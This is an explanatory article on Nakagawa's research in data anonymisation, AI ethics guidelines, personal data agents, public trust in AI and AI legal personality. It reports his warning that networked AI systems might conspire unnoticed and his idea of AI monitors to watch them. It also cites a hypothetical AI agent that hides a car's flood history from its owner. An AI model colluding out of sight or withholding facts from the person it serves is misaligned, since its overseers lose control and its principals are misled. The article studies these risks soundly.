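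*Designing a Location Trace Anonymization Contest* (2023), by Takao Murakami, Nakagawa and others, describes a contest in anonymising records of people's movements. Each person had a trace of 400 positions on a map of 1,024 regions. The organisers separately scored the risk of matching a trace to a person and the risk of reconstructing where that person had been. They showed that a data set can be perfectly safe by the first measure but unsafe by the second. In the contest, methods that resisted reconstruction also resisted matching if the team had assigned the pseudonyms properly.

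A good score in the contest means only that these rivals failed to identify people with the information and time they had. It does not guarantee protection against someone who knows more, whereas differential privacy limits the effect of a single record whatever the attacker knows about the others. The contest's advantage is that it tests the kind of data companies want to share.

### From anonymisation to law

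In 2012, before the contest began, Nakagawa wrote a chapter on databases and online content for 情報法 (*Information Law*), a book edited by Katsuya Uga and Yasuo Hasebe. The following year the railway company JR East planned to supply anonymised travel records from its Suica smart cards to other firms through Hitachi, but dropped the plan after public protest. Nakagawa and Sumino suspected that people distrusted the anonymisation and resented not having been told about such uses when they bought their cards.

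Nakagawa (2014), in *Technical Problem of Anonymity for Real Society Application*, described the dispute that followed. After a government working group published a report on personal data in December 2013, the IT industry objected that the report's approach would discourage business. Meanwhile, the EU considered Japan's legal protection inadequate and was withholding useful data, including genomic data.

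His book プライバシー保護入門 (*Introduction to Privacy Protection*), subtitled "Legal Systems and Mathematical Foundations", came out in 2016, while Japan was still working out the rules for its new category of anonymised data. KAKEN lists the book's sixth chapter among the results of the false-suspicion grant.

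## AI ethics, personal agents and the legal status of AI

Nakagawa's privacy research dealt with companies that hold people's data. At RIKEN he moved on to software that makes decisions, and to who is responsible for it when something goes wrong. He set out his views in two talks in 2019 and in a book published that September, 裏側から視るAI (*AI Seen from Behind*), subtitled "Threats, History, Ethics".

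### Responsibility and trust

In a March 2019 talk, Nakagawa discussed the journalist John Markoff's distinction between AI that extends people's abilities and AI that replaces people. Driver assistance, for example, keeps the driver "in the loop", working with the program, whereas a driverless taxi replaces the driver and the passenger only names a destination. Nakagawa added that as assistants become more complex, their users have to change too.

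Nakagawa thought the people involved might already no longer understand AI systems, whether the systems extend human abilities or replace people. One company writes the software, another supplies the training data, a third sells the product and a consumer uses it. Any of them might be to blame for an accident, so he wanted the law to settle in advance who is responsible.

His hardest case was an autonomous drone that attacks civilians by mistake. He listed six parties that might be to blame: the programmers of the basic software, the firm that used it to build the drone's AI, the defence ministry that ordered the drone, the commanders who used it, the government, and the voters who elected that government. He doubted that building ethics into military robots would help, because an army whose robots obeyed rules was bound to lose to one whose robots ignored them. He gave no argument for this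 claim, and armies that broadly follow the laws of war have often won.

Nakagawa also objected to 説明責任 (literally "responsibility to explain"), the usual Japanese translation of "accountability", because it suggests that a company has done its duty once it has explained itself. Following the legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya, he preferred to define accountability as explaining who takes responsibility, and later added compensation and redress to the definition.

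AI systems are difficult to explain. A printout of a system's internal values helps only its developers, and a simpler model that imitates the system is easier to follow but only approximates it. Nakagawa concluded that ordinary users would have to rely on trust, as they do with doctors. Few patients can check a diagnosis, but medicine has a body of tested knowledge, the state licenses doctors, and insurance pays when treatment goes wrong. He wanted AI to have equivalents of all three.

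### The threat of AI that looks weak

In *AI倫理とエージェント* ("AI ethics and agents"), a December talk to a study group at the communications ministry, Nakagawa (2019) warned about AI that looks weak. He said that many simple systems on a network can get out of control together, and that if they shared a language they might even conspire without anyone noticing. Most AI ethics, he said, instead considers whether a single system behaves well.

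His example was the flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. One trading program sells, others react to the lower price by selling too, and the market falls before a human trader can step in. No single program has to be powerful or faulty for this to happen. The example supports his point about loss of control but not his point about conspiracy, because the programs only react to prices and have no common plan.

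His remedy was a separate group of AI systems that would watch the network from outside and detect losses above a set limit. He later used the same reasoning against the European Commission's proposal, in its 2020 white paper on AI, that people should monitor systems and stop them if necessary. A person is too slow to stop a system that acts within microseconds. Nakagawa acknowledged that people would still need grounds to trust the observing systems.

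### Nine sets of guidelines

Around the end of 2019 Nakagawa compared nine sets of AI guidelines in the communications ministry's policy journal. The article, *AI 倫理指針の動向とパーソナル AI エージェント* ("Trends in AI ethics guidelines and the personal AI agent"), also identifies the intended readers of each:

| Guidelines | Issued by | Year | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | 2017 | Developers, policymakers |
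| Ethical Guidelines | Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | 2017 | Developers, AI itself |
| AI development guidelines | Communications ministry | 2017 | Developers |
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 | IEEE (engineers' association) | 2017 | Mainly developers, also policymakers |
| Ethically Aligned Design, first edition | IEEE | 2019 | Mainly developers, also policymakers |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Japan's Cabinet Office | 2019 | Developers, users, policymakers |
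| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission's expert group | 2019 | Developers, policymakers |
| Recommendation on AI | OECD | 2019 | Policymakers |
| AI utilisation guidelines | Communications ministry | 2019 | Developers, policymakers, consumers |

Nakagawa checked nine documents for sixteen themes. All nine cover privacy and well-being. The four from 2017 also cover keeping AI under human control, though the Japanese society's does so only partly. The five from 2019 don't cover human control, but they all cover trust, which none of the 2017 documents do.

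He attributed the change to declining fears of superintelligence. Books by Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom had spread these fears, but by 2019 he considered human-level AI a distant prospect and thought attention had moved to systems already in use. The change could also have come from a different set of authors, but IEEE and the communications ministry issued guidelines in both years, and both dropped control and added trust. IEEE's two documents are the better evidence, since the ministry's second document was about using AI rather than developing it.

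Nakagawa asked whom each document addresses because its audience indicates what it was meant to achieve. Developers want to advance the technology or sell products, so they may ignore advice that gets in the way. To have an effect, guidelines therefore need to reach policymakers, who can compel developers to act. Unusually, the Japanese society's ninth article addresses AI itself, requiring any AI that becomes a member of society to follow the same rules as the society's human members.

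Nakagawa concluded that the guidelines were converging and that companies had begun turning them into rules for their own products. He also expected technical standards to have more influence than the guidelines. He wrote partly as an insider, having served on an IEEE committee, helped to write the Cabinet Office's principles and sat on the ministry council behind the utilisation guidelines. He thought the IEEE documents dealt best with misuse, and considered the 2019 edition the only one with a concrete design for his next subject, the personal AI agent.

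### How a personal AI agent would work

A personal AI agent is software that manages a person's data on their behalf. Nakagawa's version stores the data with the owner's conditions for their use, such as the permitted purposes, how long a company may keep the data, and whether it may copy them or pass them on. Earlier systems required people to write all their conditions at the start, which he thought only an IT specialist could do. His agent would start with few conditions and learn more from the owner's answers.

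In an invented example, Emi's agent holds her step counts and heart-rate records, with two conditions: no company may pass on the data or keep it for more than a year. An insurer offers her a discount in return for the data.

1. The insurer states what it wants (both records), why (to set her premium), for how long (six months) and who else will see them (a marketing firm).
2. The agent compares this with Emi's conditions. Six months is acceptable but the marketing firm is not, so the agent proposes the same deal without it.
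3. The insurer agrees. None of Emi's conditions covers the setting of premiums, so the agent asks her.
4. She allows it for step counts only. The agent saves her answer as a new condition and sends the insurer the step counts.

The agent can handle the next insurer's request for step counts by itself. But if a gym requests them in order to set membership fees, the agent has to decide whether the purpose is the same. It saves Emi little work if it always asks her, but if it guesses, it may release data she would have withheld.

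In his December 2019 talk, Nakagawa also made a political case for the agent. He saw three possible futures: state control through data, rule by large technology companies, and a stronger democracy. Democracy assumes that citizens make free and informed choices, but he thought most people fell far short of this in such a complex information environment. An agent could close that gap. By his own distinction, it would be an extension of its owner only while the owner still made the important choices.

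### From before birth to after death

Nakagawa wanted the agent to serve a person for life and beyond. A parent would run it before the child's birth and in early childhood, using an electronic version of the mother-and-child health handbook that Japanese families keep. As the handbook came to include genetic data, parents would need help managing it. The child would later take over the agent, but Nakagawa left open when, and what to do if parent and child disagreed.

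Nakagawa distinguished biological death from "informational death", the point at which people can no longer manage their data. With dementia, informational death may come years before biological death. The agent could continue to apply the conditions it had learned, and he recommended that owners record in advance who should take charge of it. He was working on these questions at the time under the grant on death led by Akiko Orita.

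After a death, heirs may not know which accounts exist, and a bank may refuse to tell them. The dead person's email may show which accounts exist, but it may also contain private information about living people. Nakagawa thought that heirs therefore could not lawfully read the messages, even with the dead person's permission. They could not check whether the messages contained such information without reading them.

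This is a strict view of the law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts purely personal and household activities, so the email company that opens the account may face more legal risk than a family member who reads the messages.

Nakagawa proposed that the agent read the messages itself. It would list the assets for the heirs and delete or lock private information about living people. To do so, it would have to work out whom a message was about and whether that person was still alive, a problem in natural language processing that he considered difficult but perhaps solvable. For accounts held by outside companies, any agreement made before the death would apply. Without one, he thought a legally qualified third party would have to step in.

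### PATH-AI and the question of trust

An agent with this much power over a person's affairs needs that person's trust. One of Nakagawa's slides from December 2019 shows the agent asking, "Can you trust me?" He answered at the time that people judge a system by whether its operator's products have caused accidents and whether the operator has kept its promises and paid compensation. He also suggested that an information bank (a company that manages people's data for them) or a large online platform might provide the agent. This creates a conflict of interest, because a platform that profits from personal data would have to protect users' data from its own business.

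Trust was also the main subject of PATH-AI, a project on privacy, agency and trust that Nakagawa led from January 2020 to March 2023. The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded the Japanese side. The British partners were the Alan Turing Institute, where David Leslie led the work, and the University of Edinburgh. According to Nakagawa's final report, *PATH－AI*, the researchers combined legal and cultural studies with surveys and interviews, though the pandemic limited the exchange with Britain on cultural differences.

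Ohya, who led the legal work, distinguished three ways of relying on someone else:

- In agency, the client can judge the work as it proceeds, so the main safeguard is transparency.
- In authority, as with a doctor, the client can't judge the work, but the state can test the expert in advance and issue a licence.
- In trust, as with someone who manages an inheritance, nobody can specify the right decisions in advance. The manager must justify them afterwards and pay for any that were improper.

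Emi's request is close to an agency relationship, since she can check what her agent sends. An agent that manages the affairs of someone with dementia is closer to a trust, and needs someone who can pay.

Osamu Sakura's group studied cultural differences by comparing online pictures of people and robots. In pictures found through Japanese searches, people and robots often look at something else together, while in those found through English searches they more often face each other. The group suggested that Japanese people see robots more as members of their own community. A survey of 1,057 people in Japan complicates any simple explanation based on animism, the belief that objects have life or spirit. Only 12% felt life in stones, but 64% rejected the idea that it is fine to kick a robot because it feels no pain. People who felt no life in stones were more likely to object to kicking robots.

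Nakagawa's 2021 survey asked 501 members of the public and 23 experts about medical AI, while James Wright interviewed about 30 people in Britain. Of the 501, 406 wanted to decide who could use their data from a medical chat app, and for what purpose. A personal agent would let them do this. However, the survey included only people who had heard of at least one of the technologies it covered. About 49% had downloaded Japan's COVID contact-tracing app, compared with an estimated 20% of the population.

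The answers also show that people's views were unsettled. Of the 501 respondents, 145 said both that AI should be used only if it was 100% safe and that it could be used if the expected benefits clearly outweighed the harm. Nakagawa suspected that they had assumed the AI was already safe when they answered the second question.

In 2022 he surveyed almost 4,900 people about AI in medicine, law and government, comparing the public with people who worked or had trained in each field:

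| Use of AI | Trust it: public | Trust it: professionals | Use as advice only: public | Use as advice only: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and surgery | 15.8% | 17.1% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Triage (ranking patients by urgency) | 16.2% | 18.2% | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| Policy decisions | 15.3% | 21.6% | 72.6% | 79.0% |

Most people were willing to let a professional consult a system that they did not trust. The low figures for trust may be partly due to the wording, which offered one answer for trust and four reasons for distrust. The preference for human judgement is clearer, and it is more consistent with an AI adviser than with an agent that signs contracts by itself.

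### Should AI have legal personality?

In his later work, Nakagawa asks whether such an agent could hold rights and duties, as a company does. In December 2025 he published a review of the debate and a chapter on it in a book for general readers. The book's editor, Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, describes it in *AI Ethics* (2026) as a collection of problem statements by twelve researchers and "merely a starting point".

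Nakagawa (2024) begins his team's poster for fiscal 2024 with Lawrence Solum, an American legal scholar who in 1992 replied to the claim that AI can't be a legal person because it lacks something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum argued that if an AI behaved as though it had these things, there would be no concrete grounds for denying that it did. Critics also say that punishing an AI would not satisfy its victims, because it feels no pain. Solum answered that criminal law punishes companies, which feel no pain either. The comparison is imperfect, since a fine on a company hurts its owners and perhaps its managers, while a fine on an AI might hurt nobody.

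Samir Chopra and Laurence White shifted the debate to contracts in 2011. Suppose an AI agent buys a used car for its owner after reading that the car was once flooded, but doesn't tell him. His right to complain may depend on whether he "knew" about the flood. If the agent is only a tool, its knowledge automatically counts as his. Chopra and White doubted that this still makes sense for complex AI. They wanted rules under which the agent itself could legally know something, and that knowledge could then be attributed to its owner. According to Nakagawa's report of September 2024, they considered the choice of legal status an economic matter and the refusal of any status mere nostalgia.

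Nakagawa chose Marshall (2023) to represent the firmest opposition. Marshall objects that nobody has properly assessed AI's effects, that people do not recognise its biases, and that no safeguards exist to make it obey the law or limit its dangers. Until this changes, Marshall wants society to keep AI in a marginal role. These are strong reasons for delay, but they apply equally to AI used as a tool, and they would no longer hold if the safeguards existed.

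Ugo Pagallo rejects full legal personality for AI but would test limited forms of liability in special zones, like those where Japan has tried out new regulations since 2003.

Nakagawa's own view is closest to Pagallo's. In the 2024 report he wrote that AI is still far from being equivalent to a human in law, even if it matches human intelligence, but that it can realistically do legal work of the kind companies do, such as making contracts. The question for him is therefore how much legal capacity to grant. On the fiscal 2025 poster, Nakagawa (2025) distinguishes three arrangements:

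- **Plain tool:** the owner gives detailed orders and is responsible for everything the agent does.
- **Insured tool:** the agent acts more freely, and the owner pays for insurance against the losses it causes.
- **Corporate AI:** the agent has at least some legal personality and pays for losses from its own assets.

He argues that corporate AI could compensate its owner faster, and that an agent with more assets would deserve more trust. On the earlier poster, he makes assets a condition for a fiduciary relationship, which legally obliges a representative to act in the client's interest. A mere tool can't have this relationship because it owns nothing.

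The main difficulty is that a corporate AI's assets may not cover the losses it causes. If a corporate AI with ¥5 million causes a loss of ¥20 million, the victim could lose ¥15 million, whereas the victim could claim the full amount from the owner if the agent were a tool and its owner were liable. A business could also deliberately put a risky agent into a poorly funded company. Insurance or a minimum level of capital could reduce the risk. Nakagawa mentions that a corporate AI might buy insurance, but does not say who would provide its initial assets.

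Insurance also leaves room for disputes. If an agent books the wrong flight, Nakagawa expects it to be hard to settle whether the owner gave a vague instruction or the software misinterpreted a clear one. A good agent would detect when it was about to exceed its authority and request approval. It would need to do this less often if its owner defined that authority more precisely. He treats the balance as a problem of interface design, the same problem that arose with Emi's agent and the gym.

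The fiscal 2025 poster also lists a conference paper on trust as the basis of a society shared by people and AI agents. In it he argues that people already trust AI's output at least as much as humans'. In one study he cites, 53,314 people in 26 countries rated news selection by AI about as highly as selection by editors. In another, 1,100 people accepted advice on image recognition about equally from AI and from humans. These studies are better evidence that people trust AI about as much as humans than that they trust it more, and they concern advice. His own 2022 survey found much less trust in AI when the decisions were about surgery or public policy. None of this research tested whether people would let an agent spend their money.
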